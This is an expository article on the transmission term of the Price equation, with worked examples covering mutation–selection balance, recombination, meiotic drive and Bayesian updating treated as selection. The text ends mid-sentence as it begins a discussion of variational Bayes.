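# What the transmission term of the Price equation represents in evolution, Bayesian inference and gradient learning

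## What is the transmission term?

The Price equation is an identity from evolutionary theory that splits any change in a population's average for a measured quantity into two parts. The selection term is the change due to some members of the population leaving more descendants or copies than others. The transmission term is the change due to descendants differing from their ancestors. If tall plants set more seed than short ones, the selection term is positive, and the average height of the next generation tends to rise. If all the seedlings then grow shorter than their parents because the soil is poorer, the transmission term is negative, which lowers the average.

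Biologists have mostly used the Price equation to study selection. According to Queller's *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (2017), the best-known results derived from it all require the transmission term to be close to zero or uninteresting enough to set aside. But the algebra doesn't require genes or organisms. Gardner (2008) describes a letter in which the equation's inventor, George Price, applied it to choosing a radio station by turning a dial.

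### Definitions

A population is any collection of members: organisms, genes, groups of organisms, apples in a shop. Label the members, or the types of member, with an index i. Each type has four numbers attached to it:

- its frequency qᵢ, the share of the population that it makes up before the change (the shares add up to 1);
- its character zᵢ, which can be any measurement at all, such as a height or the number of copies of a gene;
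- its fitness wᵢ, the number of descendants or copies that each member of the type leaves;
- the average character of those descendants, z′ᵢ.

The population average of the character is z̄ = Σqᵢzᵢ, where Σ means "add up over all types", and average fitness is w̄ = Σqᵢwᵢ. E is the same kind of average, applied to whatever is in the brackets after it. The covariance of fitness and character is Cov(w, z) = E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive when members with a high character value tend to leave more descendants, and negative when they tend to leave fewer.

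The share of the new population that descends from type i is q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. Offspring are indexed by their parent's type, even if they don't resemble the parent. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, gives the example of a parent 160 cm tall whose child grows to 170 cm because of a mutation. The child still counts as a descendant of the 160 cm type and raises that type's z′. If we sorted the children by their own heights instead, the mutation would appear as a change in frequencies, and we couldn't distinguish it from selection.

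### Derivation

The change in the average is the new average minus the old one:

Δz̄ = Σq′ᵢz′ᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ

Now add and subtract Σq′ᵢzᵢ, which is the average that the new population would have had if every descendant had matched its ancestor exactly. Regrouping gives

Δz̄ = Σ(q′ᵢ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σq′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

With Δ for a difference and a dot for "multiply item by item and add up", the same line reads

**Δz̄ = Δq·z + q′·Δz**

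The product Δq·z is the effect of changing the frequencies while the characters keep their old values, and q′·Δz is the effect of then changing the characters at the new frequencies.

The more familiar form comes from putting in the definition of q′ᵢ. The selection part becomes Σqᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ, which equals Cov(w, z)/w̄. The transmission part becomes Σqᵢ(wᵢ/w̄)Δzᵢ, which equals E(wΔz)/w̄. Multiplying through by w̄ gives

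**w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)**

These steps follow Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, and assume nothing about heredity. The equation would hold even if descendants were assigned to ancestors at random, since it only rewrites the difference between two averages, which is why Frank calls it a mathematical tautology. It yields no predictions without the fitnesses and the changes in character, and it can't be used to follow a population through several rounds of selection without further assumptions. *The Value of Price*, an article in *Biological Theory*, therefore treats the equation as a description of evolutionary change that doesn't explain anything by itself.

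### A worked example

Suppose a population has two parents. One has a character value of 1 and leaves one offspring, and the other has a value of 3 and leaves three. Each offspring's value is 0.5 lower than its parent's.

| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Character z | 1 | 3 |
| Fitness w | 1 | 3 |
| Frequency before, q | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of offspring, q′ | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Average character of offspring, z′ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
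| Change in character, Δz | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The parents' average is 2. The four offspring have values 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which also average 2, so the averages alone would suggest that nothing had happened.

A's line fell in frequency by 1/4 and B's line rose by 1/4, so the selection part is (−1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 3) = 0.5. The transmission part is (1/4 × −0.5) + (3/4 × −0.5) = −0.5, which cancels the selection part.

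The covariance form gives the same answer on a different scale. Average fitness is 2 and the average of w times z is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so Cov(w, z) = 5 − 4 = 1. The average of w times Δz is (−0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −1. These values are twice 0.5 and −0.5 because the covariance form multiplies every term by w̄ = 2. Many authors remove this factor by scaling fitness so that its average is 1.

### Why fitness appears in the transmission term

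In the example both lines slipped by the same 0.5, so the effect of the weighting isn't visible. If only A's offspring had slipped, the transmission part would have been 1/4 × −0.5 = −0.125. If only B's three offspring had slipped, it would have been 3/4 × −0.5 = −0.375. A shift in B's line moves the new average three times as far as the same shift in A's because three times as many offspring carry it.

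A parent with no offspring contributes nothing to the term, whatever its offspring might have been like. Frank imagines a population in which healthy individuals transmit their character faithfully, while very sick individuals would transmit it with a heavy bias but never breed. A plain average of Δz over all parents would include this hypothetical bias. The weighted average E(wΔz) is zero, which is correct, since no biased offspring exist. (An alternative partition uses the plain average and adjusts the selection term to compensate.)

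The same holds where nothing reproduces. Mann uses an example of Price's in which a shopper picks apples, and each apple counts as its own descendant. Three apples have quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, with an average of 0.5. The shopper handles all of them roughly, which lowers each one's quality by 0.05, and buys only the best. Average quality goes from 0.5 in the shop to 0.85 in the basket. Selection adds 0.4 and transmission subtracts 0.05. If the shopper had bruised only the two apples left on the shelf, the transmission term would have been zero, because neither is in the basket.

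### What falls into the term

The transmission term contains every change that does not come from differences in the number of copies. Queller lists a change of environment, regression to the mean, mutation, and selection within the parental units. Frank adds lightning and the arrival of a new food source to show that the list is open-ended. Because the term is a remainder, its size alone does not identify the process behind it.

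Chance can contribute to either term. Because w is the number of offspring a parent actually had, chance variation in that number belongs to the selection term, as Queller points out, even though few biologists would call it selection. Chance in which of a parent's two gene copies reaches the offspring alters z′, so it belongs to the transmission term.

The contents of the transmission term depend on the analyst's choice of character to measure, units to count, and length of step.

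**The character.** Suppose the two parents' genes alone would have given them values of 1.5 and 2.5, but a bad season lowered A's value to 1 and a good one raised B's to 3. Their offspring inherit only the genetic part, so A's offspring average 1.5 and B's average 2.5, and the population average rises from 2 to 2.25. If z is the visible trait, selection accounts for +0.5 and transmission for −0.25, because B's offspring fall back towards the middle. If z is instead the *breeding value*, meaning the part of the trait that a parent passes on, selection accounts for +0.25 and the transmission term is zero, even though the animals and their offspring are the same. Evolutionary biologists make this switch on purpose. Frank describes the search for a character that stays stable between ancestor and descendant, so that Δz goes to zero and only selection is left to analyse.

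The size of the transmission term depends on which units we choose. Suppose the two parents form one family in a larger population, and offspring copy their parents exactly. The family's average rises from 2 to 2.5 because B leaves three times as many offspring as A. This increase of 0.5 is entirely selection if the units are individuals, but if the units are families, it is a change within one unit, so it enters that family's Δz and therefore the transmission term. A group's Δz can always be split by another Price equation into a selection term and a transmission term for its members, and the split can be repeated at every level of the population.

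**The length of the step.** The transmission term depends on when one counts the offspring, as Price (1970) warned in *Selection and Covariance*. Suppose a parent has one copy of a gene out of a possible two, a frequency of 1/2, and passes it to two of the four offspring it conceives. A biologist who counts at conception finds a frequency of 1/2 among the transmitted copies, so Δz is 0. If one of the two carriers then dies young, a biologist who counts the survivors finds a frequency of 1/3, so Δz is −1/6. That death is selection by any ordinary standard, but counting later moves part of its effect into the transmission term. Price therefore advised using the full equation, with both terms, whenever the count includes the effects of selection after conception. In his non-genetic example, a student's chance of passing a course depends on IQ. The covariance alone gives the difference in average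 IQ between those who enter and those who finish, provided that nobody's IQ changes during the course. Otherwise, the equation also needs the transmission term.

### Members without ancestors

The equation as derived so far assumes that every member of the new population descends from some member of the old one. Immigrants break the assumption, and so does an idea that somebody invents from nothing. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, extended the equation to arbitrary connections between ancestors and descendants, with the Price equation as a special case. Frank gives a simplified version. Let p be the fraction of the new population that has no ancestors in the old one, and let z̄* be the average character of these newcomers. Then

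Δz̄ = (1 − p)[Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)]/w̄ + p(z̄* − z̄)

If one immigrant with character value 7 joins the four offspring of the worked example, it makes up one fifth of the new population. The selection and transmission terms still cancel, and the third term is 1/5 × (7 − 2) = 1, so the average rises from 2 to 3. Without the third term, we would have to invent a parent for the immigrant, and the transmission term would then include the difference between the immigrant and that invented parent.

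### Where the equation and its names came from

Price trained as a chemist, worked on the Manhattan Project and became a science writer. He moved to London at the end of 1967 and taught himself evolutionary theory, first in libraries and then at the Galton Laboratory of University College London. According to Frank (1995), in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*, he worked in the field for about seven years, from 1967 to 1974.

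Price's 1970 note, two pages in *Nature*, is about gene frequencies. It uses z for the number of offspring and q for the character, which can confuse a modern reader. Most of the note covers the covariance. The transmission term appears in the derivation as a sum, which Price expected to be zero, apart from sampling effects, whenever gamete formation and fertilization are random with respect to the gene. Alan Robertson and C. C. Li had published similar covariance formulas a few years earlier, but Robertson's had no transmission term. Price's second paper on the subject, in 1972, gave the general form and applied it to groups nested within a population. A manuscript on selection in general, from around 1970, came out only in 1995, after Frank found it among the papers of the biologist W. D. Hamilton.

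The term has never had a settled name. In 1930 Ronald Fisher, the statistician and geneticist, separated natural selection from the rest of evolutionary change, which he attributed to the "environment". Frank finds that word confusing because it has to cover mutation as well as weather. Gardner writes of change due to transmission, and Queller of biased transmission. In a companion article on the levels of selection, Frank (2012) contrasts "transmission bias" with "selection bias" and compares their sizes. Mann traces the label "transmission bias" to the term's early association with that one process, and prefers to divide evolutionary change into "selection, and everything else". Mann's phrase is the most accurate, but it is hard to use in a sentence. "Transmission term" is the usual compromise, though it also has to cover things like a change in the soil.

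### Bayes' rule, gradient descent and a single equation

Two procedures from outside biology also turn an old state into a new one.

*Bayes' rule* updates the probabilities of competing hypotheses when data arrive. The new probability of a hypothesis (its posterior) is its old probability (its prior) times the probability it assigned to the data (its likelihood), divided by the average likelihood over all hypotheses.

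*Gradient descent* improves a model by adjusting its parameter vector θ, the list of numbers that defines the model. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each number would affect the model's error, then moves θ in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The distance it moves depends on a chosen step size η.

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives both of these, along with natural selection and a range of modern optimizers, from the Price equation. The general formula is Δθ = Mf + b + ξ, where Mf is a scaled force, b is a bias and ξ is noise. The bias comes from the transmission term. In natural selection, this term is easy to interpret because parents can be compared with their offspring. But a model in training is often a single parameter vector that changes at every step, with no competitors or offspring.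 Does the transmission term represent the same kind of process in evolution, Bayesian updating and an optimizer, or is it one name for several different things?

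## What do mutation and recombination put into it?

Mutation, recombination and unfair inheritance all make offspring differ from their parents. Mutation is the easiest to trace through the Price equation. In an organism that reproduces by copying itself, such as a bacterium, each offspring has one parent and differs from it genetically only where the copying went wrong.

### Mutation and mean fitness

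Our example is an asexual, haploid population, whose members reproduce without mating and carry a single copy of each gene. The character can be any measurement, and here we use fitness itself. Fitness then appears in the equation twice, as the number of copies each type leaves and as the quantity whose average we follow.

The preprint *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) derives the transmission term for mutation. Type i has fitness wᵢ, and a fraction Qᵢⱼ of its offspring belong to type j. The average fitness of its offspring is ΣQᵢⱼwⱼ, summed over all types j. Subtracting the parent's fitness wᵢ from this average gives τᵢ, the average effect of mutation on the fitness of type i's offspring. If 5% of a type's offspring carry a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.1, and the rest are exact copies, τ is 0.05 × (−0.1) = −0.005.

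Each type contributes a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation, and its offspring have an average fitness of wᵢ + τᵢ. The new mean is

w̄′ = Σqᵢwᵢ(wᵢ + τᵢ)/w̄ = [E(w²) + E(wτ)]/w̄

Subtracting the old mean, and using the fact that the variance of fitness is Var(w) = E(w²) − w̄², gives

**Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄ + E(wτ)/w̄**

Setting z = w in the Price equation and dividing by w̄ gives this equation, because the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. Frank writes the selection part for any character as βVar(w)/w̄, where β is the slope of the character on fitness. For fitness itself, β is 1. A variance can't be negative, so selection alone never lowers mean fitness here. Without mutation, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the rise in mean fitness due to selection to the variance in fitness.

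Suppose that type A has a fitness of 1.0 and makes up 90% of the population, while type B has a fitness of 0.9 and makes up the other 10%. Of A's offspring, 5% are B's, and B always breeds true. Mean fitness is 0.99. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0009. Only A's offspring mutate, so E(wτ) is 0.9 × 1.0 × −0.005 = −0.0045. The two add up to −0.0036, and dividing by 0.99 barely changes this, so mean fitness falls from 0.99 to about 0.9864. Selection first raises A's share from 90% to 90.9%, and mutation then turns 5% of A's offspring into B's, which leaves A with 86.4%. (The second stage has the same form as the prediction step in Bayesian tracking.)

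The transmission term contains mutation alone only if each type has the same fitness in both generations, which is also a condition for Iacovacci's reading of τ as a causal effect. A hard winter that lowered everyone's fitness would change the term even without mutation. The condition can also fail when fitness depends on how common each type is. Iacovacci argues that if this dependence is weak, the error is negligible, at most about 10⁻⁷ with values realistic for microbes. However, the argument includes only the frequency shifts caused by mutation, not those caused by selection.

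Suppose that in the example nobody mutates, and that everyone's fitness falls by 0.001 for each percentage point that A gains, which is at the low end of the range that Iacovacci considers realistic. Selection raises A's share by 0.9 points, which adds 0.0009 to mean fitness. The general fall in fitness subtracts the same amount, so the mean stays at 0.99. The transmission part is therefore −0.0009 even without mutation.

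The effect of mutation on the transmission term also depends on the character chosen. Most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so they lower the term when fitness is the character. But if mutations are as likely to raise body size as to lower it, they add variation without moving the mean, and the expected term is zero when size is the character. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2013) makes the same assumption about the trait in its simplest model.

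### Mutation–selection balance and the error threshold

In the example, mutation outweighs selection, so A becomes rarer, and both terms change as its frequency p falls. Before division by w̄, the selection term is p(1 − p) × 0.01 and the transmission term is −p × 0.005. They cancel at p = 0.5, where they are +0.0025 and −0.0025. Mean fitness then stays at 0.95, in a mutation–selection balance, although A still leaves more offspring and still mutates.

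In general, if mutation turns a fraction μ of A's offspring into B's, and B's fitness is lower by s, the frequency of B at balance is

q = μ/s

which here is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, obtains the same formula with the frequency of the harmful type as the character. In organisms with two copies of each gene, a harmful mutation may be recessive, meaning that it does damage only in individuals with two copies of it. Selection against a rare recessive mutation is weak because few individuals have two copies, and the balance moves up to q = √(μ/s). With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a cost of 0.1, the harmful version settles at a frequency of 0.0001 in the haploid case and 0.01 in the recessive case.

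The table shows where the two-type population settles at different mutation rates.

| Mutation rate μ | Frequency of A | Var(w) | E(wτ) | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | +0.0009 | −0.0009 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 50% | +0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0.95 |
| 0.09 | 10% | +0.0009 | −0.0009 | 0.91 |
| 0.10 or more | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

At balance, mutation rates of 1% and 9% give the same transmission term. At the higher rate, each A loses nine times as many offspring to mutation, but there are only a ninth as many A's. The size of the term is therefore a poor guide to the mutation rate.

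The mutation rate in the last row is above the chemist Manfred Eigen's *error threshold*, beyond which selection can no longer maintain the fittest type. A leaves 1.0 offspring for every 0.9 that B leaves. A loses this advantage once a tenth of its offspring are of type B, because it then leaves no more copies of itself than B does.

The threshold is the mutation rate at which the last balance that includes A disappears. Above that rate, the transmission term is larger than the selection term at every frequency of A above zero. Iacovacci describes the threshold as the point where the loss from mutation exactly cancels the gain from variation in fitness, but that can't be the whole definition, because the two terms cancel at every balance in the table, including those where A is common.

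Eigen was interested in the first self-copying molecules, which had no enzymes to correct copying errors. A longer sequence has more places for an error. If copying goes wrong at one nucleotide in 1,000, and any error reduces fitness by 10%, the perfect sequence can be at most 105 nucleotides long, because beyond that length fewer than 90% of its copies are perfect. Frank describes the resulting paradox that a sequence this short can't encode an error-correcting enzyme, but can't get longer without one.

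Frank's condition for a sequence of n nucleotides is n < 1/(μs), where μ is now the error rate per nucleotide. With the same numbers, the limit is 10,000 instead of 105. The limits differ because Frank assumes that each error adds damage, and his limit is the length at which the expected damage exceeds the highest possible fitness. The limit in the two-type model is the length at which the fittest type disappears, which is much shorter.

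### How large is the mutational input?

To measure what mutation contributes, biologists breed organisms in a way that nearly removes selection. They start many lines from the same ancestor and continue each line from a single individual or pair, picked at random in every generation, so a harmful mutation survives or disappears mostly by chance. In the worm experiment behind *Evolution of a Higher Intracellular Oxidizing Environment in Caenorhabditis elegans*, each line was continued from one worm per generation for 250 generations. With one worm per generation, selection works only against mutations that reduce fitness by more than about 25%.

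These experiments don't measure quite the same thing as the transmission term. If all types mutate at the same rate μ, Iacovacci's mutation term splits into

E(wτ)/w̄ = μE(γ) + μCov(w, γ)/w̄

where γ is the average effect of one mutation on the offspring of a given type. When every line leaves one successor, there is no variation in fitness to weight by, and only μE(γ) remains. The covariance is negative if fitter types have more to lose from a mutation, and positive if they have more to gain. Differences in the mutation rate can matter in the same way. Matsuba, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Invariance (?) of Mutational Parameters for Relative Fitness Over 400 Generations*, cite growing evidence that individuals in poor condition may accumulate mutational damage faster. In a natural population such individuals would leave few offspring, so less of their damage would reach the next generation.

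Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024), in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal*, ran the first experiment of this kind on a mammal. They founded 55 lines from one pair of inbred mice and mated brothers to sisters for 21 generations, choosing the breeding pairs at random. They also froze embryos descended from the founders, thawed them when the lines reached generation 16, and bred the resulting mice alongside the lines as controls. Body weight and tail length fell by 0.04% to 0.3% per generation. Litter size and the number of surviving offspring, the two proxies for fitness, fell by about 0.2% per generation, but the confidence intervals included zero.

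Tail length fell by 5.0% over the experiment, but the lines' tails were only 1.1% shorter than those of the frozen controls, so most of the fall came from changes in the environment. Litter size rose by 13.5% over the same period, even though the lines' litters were 3.6% smaller than the controls'. If we applied the Price equation to the mutated lines alone, the transmission term would include the whole change in each trait, apart from any effect of leftover selection. For litter size, the term would be positive even though mutation apparently made litters smaller.

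Estimates for other species vary. Early experiments on fruit flies implied that viability, the chance of surviving to adulthood, fell by at least 1% per generation, but Chebib and colleagues note that critics have questioned whether the control chromosomes were stable. Later worm experiments with frozen controls found a loss of around 0.1% per generation. The loss almost vanished in worm populations of ten individuals, which suggests that most of it came from mutations harmful enough for even weak selection to remove. Before the mouse study, researchers used invertebrate data to estimate that the loss in humans would be 1% to 5% per generation if selection stopped entirely. Chebib and colleagues conclude from their mice that the loss should not be a concern in the foreseeable future.

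Results for algae are also mixed. *Spontaneous Mutation Accumulation in Multiple Strains of the Green Alga, Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* reports declines in both of its fitness tests, but maximum growth rate fell nearly three times as much per generation in the first test as in the second (3.5 × 10⁻⁵ against 1.3 × 10⁻⁵). *Fitness Effects of Spontaneous Mutations in Picoeukaryotic Marine Green Algae* reports a significant average decline in one species, *Ostreococcus tauri*, and no overall change in three others.

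The average effect of mutation also depends on the starting type. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* reports on 24 lineages from each of two virus genotypes, passed from plaque to plaque for about 25 generations. A plaque is the patch of dead cells that a single virus produces in a culture. Both genotypes lost fitness, but one lost significantly more, which means they had different values of τ.

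In a population at balance, selection makes up for the loss in every generation. If an asexual population loses 0.2% of its fitness to mutation each generation, its variance in relative fitness must be 0.002 to maintain the balance, a standard deviation of about 4.5%. A loss too small to detect reliably in 55 lines of mice can therefore accompany differences in fitness that are easier to see.

### Recombination

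Recombination creates new combinations of existing genes. It can change the average of a trait from one generation to the next even if every gene is copied perfectly and every parent has the same number of offspring.

Suppose a haploid population has two genes, one with the versions (*alleles*) A and a, the other with B and b. Half of its members are AB and half are ab. A trait has the value 1 in both of these types and 0 in Ab and aB. Members mate at random, and their offspring inherit each gene from either parent with equal probability, independently of the other gene.

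| Mating | Share of matings | Offspring | Average trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB × AB | 1/4 | All AB | 1 |
| AB × ab | 1/2 | AB, ab, Ab and aB in equal numbers | 0.5 |
| ab × ab | 1/4 | All ab | 1 |

The average trait falls from 1 to 0.75. Every parent left the same number of offspring, so the selection term is zero and the transmission term is −0.25.

If the character is the frequency of allele A, it is one half before and after mating, so the total change and the transmission term are both zero. Some offspring still differ from their parents, but the differences cancel in the average. Only three quarters of the offspring of AB parents carry A, a change of −0.25, while one quarter of the offspring of ab parents carry it, a change of +0.25. If the units are gene copies instead of individuals, no changes have to cancel, because each copy of A leaves only copies of A.

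Recombination affects the term here because the trait depends on the combination of alleles. If the trait were the number of capital letters, its average would be 1 in both generations. The sign of the term depends on the starting population. In a population with equal numbers of Ab and aB, the average trait rises from 0 to 0.25, so the transmission term is +0.25.

Recombination also differs from mutation in that its effect shrinks toward zero. If the population that started as AB and ab keeps mating at random, the average falls to 0.75, then 0.625, then 0.5625, and approaches 0.5. The transmission term halves each time, from −0.25 to −0.125 to −0.0625, because recombination only breaks up associations between genes, and fewer remain each generation.

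If selection keeps restoring the associations, the term doesn't shrink. Suppose all Ab and aB individuals die before breeding. The adults are always half AB and half ab, and their newborn offspring have an average trait value of 0.75. If we count from newborns to newborns, selection adds 0.25 by removing the mismatched types, and transmission subtracts 0.25 when the survivors mate. Selection and mutation can balance in the same way. But if we count from adults to adults, all the parents have a trait value of 1, and so do all the offspring that live long enough to be counted. Both terms are then zero, because the deaths and the recombination cancel within a single step.

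### Meiotic drive

In organisms with two copies of each gene, a parent with two different alleles normally passes each to half of its offspring. *Meiotic drive* breaks this rule in favour of one allele. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and Searle and de Villena (2022), in *The evolutionary significance of meiotic drive*, reserve the name "true meiotic drive" for distortion that arises within meiosis itself. They concentrate on females, in which meiosis produces one working egg and by-products called polar bodies, which have no further function. An allele that ends up in the egg more than half of the time leaves more copies than the other allele.

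In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka define an individual's character as the fraction of its two copies of a gene that are a given allele, so it is 0, 1/2 or 1. Suppose an allele D has a frequency of 0.1 in a randomly mating population. Then 1% of individuals have two copies of D, 18% have one (the *heterozygotes*) and 81% have none. Suppose also that all individuals have the same number of offspring, but heterozygotes pass on D 90% of the time.

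Heterozygotes have a z of 0.5, and the gene copies they transmit average 0.9, so Δz is 0.4 for them and zero for everyone else. The transmission term is 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072, and D rises from 0.1 to 0.172 in one generation without any selection among individuals.

If we count gene by gene instead, the same rise is selection. Each copy of D has a character value of 1, and each copy of the rival allele has 0. In a heterozygote, the D copy leaves 1.8 copies on average and its rival leaves 0.2. Across the whole population, D copies leave an average of 1.72 each and the others leave 0.92. The covariance is 0.072, and the transmission term is zero because each copy produces only copies of itself. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* states that the entity with the index i is, by definition, the one that selection acts on. The gene's-eye view of evolution, which *Selfish genetic elements*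 dates to the 1960s and 1970s, in effect uses the gene as that entity. This is one reason it helped biologists recognise that genes in the same body can have different fates.

Strong drive exists in nature. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, males with one copy of a chromosome called Segregation Distorter typically pass it to 95% or more of their offspring. The chromosome disables sperm that carry its rival, so it is drive only in the broader sense of the word. Females with one copy pass it to half of their offspring, so if males pass it to 95%, the average among heterozygotes is 72.5% and Δz is 0.225. At a frequency of 0.1 and with equal numbers of offspring, the transmission term would be 0.18 × 0.225 = 0.0405, a little over half of its value in the example.

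An allele with enough drive can spread even if it does serious harm (Hurst, 2019, *A century of bias in genetics and evolution*). Suppose that D kills every individual with two copies before it breeds, and that heterozygotes are healthy and still pass D on 90% of the time. At a frequency of 0.1, the selection term is −0.009 and the transmission term is still 0.072, so D spreads. Transmission raises D's frequency until it reaches 0.8, where selection cancels the effect of transmission (the terms are −0.128 and +0.128). At that frequency, 64% of newborns have two copies and die before breeding.

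Okasha and Otsuka point out that drive often goes with reduced viability. If heterozygotes survive less well, they leave fewer offspring, and the transmission term shrinks.

### The ratio of selection to transmission

The evolutionary biologist George Williams proposed that hereditary information counts as a gene, for evolutionary purposes, only if selection on it is strong compared with its own tendency to change. He asked for a selection bias "equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change". Frank turns this into a number. Where the two terms of the Price equation have opposite signs, the ratio is

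R = log₁₀(−selection term / transmission term)

R is 0 when the terms cancel, 1 when selection is ten times as strong as transmission, and −1 when selection is a tenth as strong.

For a harmful haploid mutation, R = log₁₀(sq/μ), so R depends on the harmful type's frequency q as well as on the selection coefficient s and the mutation rate μ. In the example of types A and B, mutation is five times as strong as selection when B makes up 10% of the population, so R is about −0.7. R rises to 0 when B makes up 50% and to about 0.26 at 90%. The population always moves towards the frequency where R is zero. If s is 100,000 times μ, selection is 50,000 times as strong as mutation when half the population carries the harmful type, but that type then becomes rarer until selection and mutation are equally strong.

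This makes Williams's criterion hard to apply, because at balance every gene has the same ratio, however well selection maintains it. Frank considers a weaker version, that information accumulates if selection is stronger than transmission at some frequency, but admits that this muddles Williams's clear statement. The weaker version does identify the error threshold. In the two-type model, R approaches its upper limit, log₁₀(s/μ), when nearly everyone is a B. If μ is larger than s, R is negative at every frequency and A disappears. Frank recommends looking at how the ratio changes in each problem instead of searching for one cut-off.

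The ratio also depends on how many rounds of copying occur per round of selection. Frank gives the example of animals whose males make large numbers of sperm. The cells that produce sperm divide many times in each generation, and each division is another opportunity for mutation. This is apparently why several species have a higher mutation rate in males than in females. Measured per generation, the transmission term includes the effects of all those divisions, while selection among adults happens once.

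Frank applies the same comparison to units larger than an individual. Leigh Van Valen, a palaeontologist, considered groups of related species in which asexual species keep arising from sexual ones because asexual reproduction has a short-term advantage. Sexual species last longer and split into new species more often. If asexual species arise at rate μ, and selection between groups favours sexual species at rate s, the share of asexual species settles at about μ/s. The same formula gives the frequency of a harmful mutation, but here selection within each group takes the place of mutation.

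Competition within groups works in a similar way. In one of Frank's models, an individual with competitive tendency z gets a share z/z_g of its group's output, where z_g is the group's average tendency. Competition wastes resources, so the group's total output is 1 − z_g. With groups as the units, the transmission term contains the advantage of more competitive individuals within each group, and the selection term contains the disadvantage of more competitive groups. The terms cancel at z = 1 − r, where r is the share of the variation that lies between groups. If r is 0.25, competition settles at 0.75. If the members of each group are identical, all the variation lies between groups, so r is 1 and competition falls to zero.

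## Why is it empty in exact Bayesian updating?

When data arrive, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of the hypotheses but not the hypotheses themselves. If the character is a fixed property of each hypothesis, no descendant differs from its ancestor in that character, so the transmission term is zero.

### Bayes' rule as selection

Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently noticed that Bayes' rule has the same form as the discrete *replicator equation*, a standard model of selection without mutation or sex. In this model, each type's new frequency is q′ᵢ = qᵢwᵢ/w̄. The parts of the two equations match as follows.

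| Bayesian updating | Selection |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Type |
| Prior probability | Frequency before selection |
| Likelihood | Fitness |
| Average likelihood | Mean fitness |
| Posterior probability | Frequency after selection |

In both cases the list of types or hypotheses has to be complete, so that the shares add up to 1. Shalizi describes updating as natural selection without variation in a fluctuating environment. The environment fluctuates because each new observation brings new likelihoods.

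Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and we consider the three values equally likely. We toss the coin once and it lands heads.

| Bias z | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior q | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of a head, w | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Posterior q′ | 2/15 | 5/15 | 8/15 |
| Change in bias, Δz | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean bias rises from 0.50 to 0.62. The average of likelihood times bias (wz) is 0.31, so the covariance is 0.31 − 0.25 = 0.06. Dividing by the average likelihood of 0.5 gives 0.12, which is the whole change, so the transmission term is zero. It is zero because the hypothesis "the bias is 0.8" still refers to a bias of 0.8 after the toss, just as an apple in Price's shop is the same apple when it reaches the basket.

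The length of the step makes no difference here. A second head raises the mean to about 0.694. Processing both heads together gives the same posterior and a selection term of 0.194, the sum of the two separate changes. A fixed hypothesis has only itself as a descendant, unlike a parent whose offspring survive at different rates.

### When exact updating fills the term

Whether the transmission term is zero still depends on the choice of units. Suppose the units are two hypotheses, "the coin is fair" and "the coin is biased", with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the second includes two equally likely values for the probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. Both hypotheses give heads an average probability of 0.5, so observing a head leaves their probabilities unchanged. But within the second hypothesis, the average probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.68, because 0.8 is now more likely than 0.2.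 The selection term is therefore zero and the transmission term is 2/3 × 0.18 = 0.12. As with families and individuals, selection within a unit is counted in that unit's Δz. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* develops this parallel between nested hypotheses and nested biological populations.

Whether the transmission term is zero also depends on the character z, even if the units are single hypotheses. A box holds ten balls, of which 2, 5 or 8 are red, with equal probability. We draw a red ball and keep it. The posterior is the same as for the coin. If z is the original share of red balls, the mean again rises by 0.12 through selection alone. If z is instead the probability that the *next* ball will be red, it falls from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9 under the three hypotheses, because one red ball is gone. Selection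 still adds 0.12, but transmission subtracts about 0.042, even though the updating is exact and the hypotheses are fixed.

Frank uses another such character, the relative likelihood, which is each hypothesis's likelihood divided by the average likelihood. For the coin, the relative likelihoods of a head are 0.4, 1 and 1.6, which average 1 under the prior. If they kept these values, they would average 1.24 under the posterior, so the selection term is +0.24. But the average likelihood of a head has risen from 0.5 to 0.62, so the relative likelihoods of another head are about 0.32, 0.81 and 1.29. These average 1 under the posterior, so the transmission term is −0.24.

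This cancellation doesn't depend on the data. Relative likelihoods always average 1, so rescaling removes any gain from selection. Frank compares the second term to an inertial force in mechanics that balances a direct force. In the coin example, the term reflects only the change of denominator, since the coin and the three hypotheses haven't changed.

#### Divergence from the prior

Exact updating can be expensive. To compute the average likelihood, one has to add up contributions from every hypothesis, and a model with many parameters may have far too many of them. *Variational Bayes* replaces the exact posterior with an approximation q̂, chosen from a family of distributions that is easier to handle. The aim is to maximize

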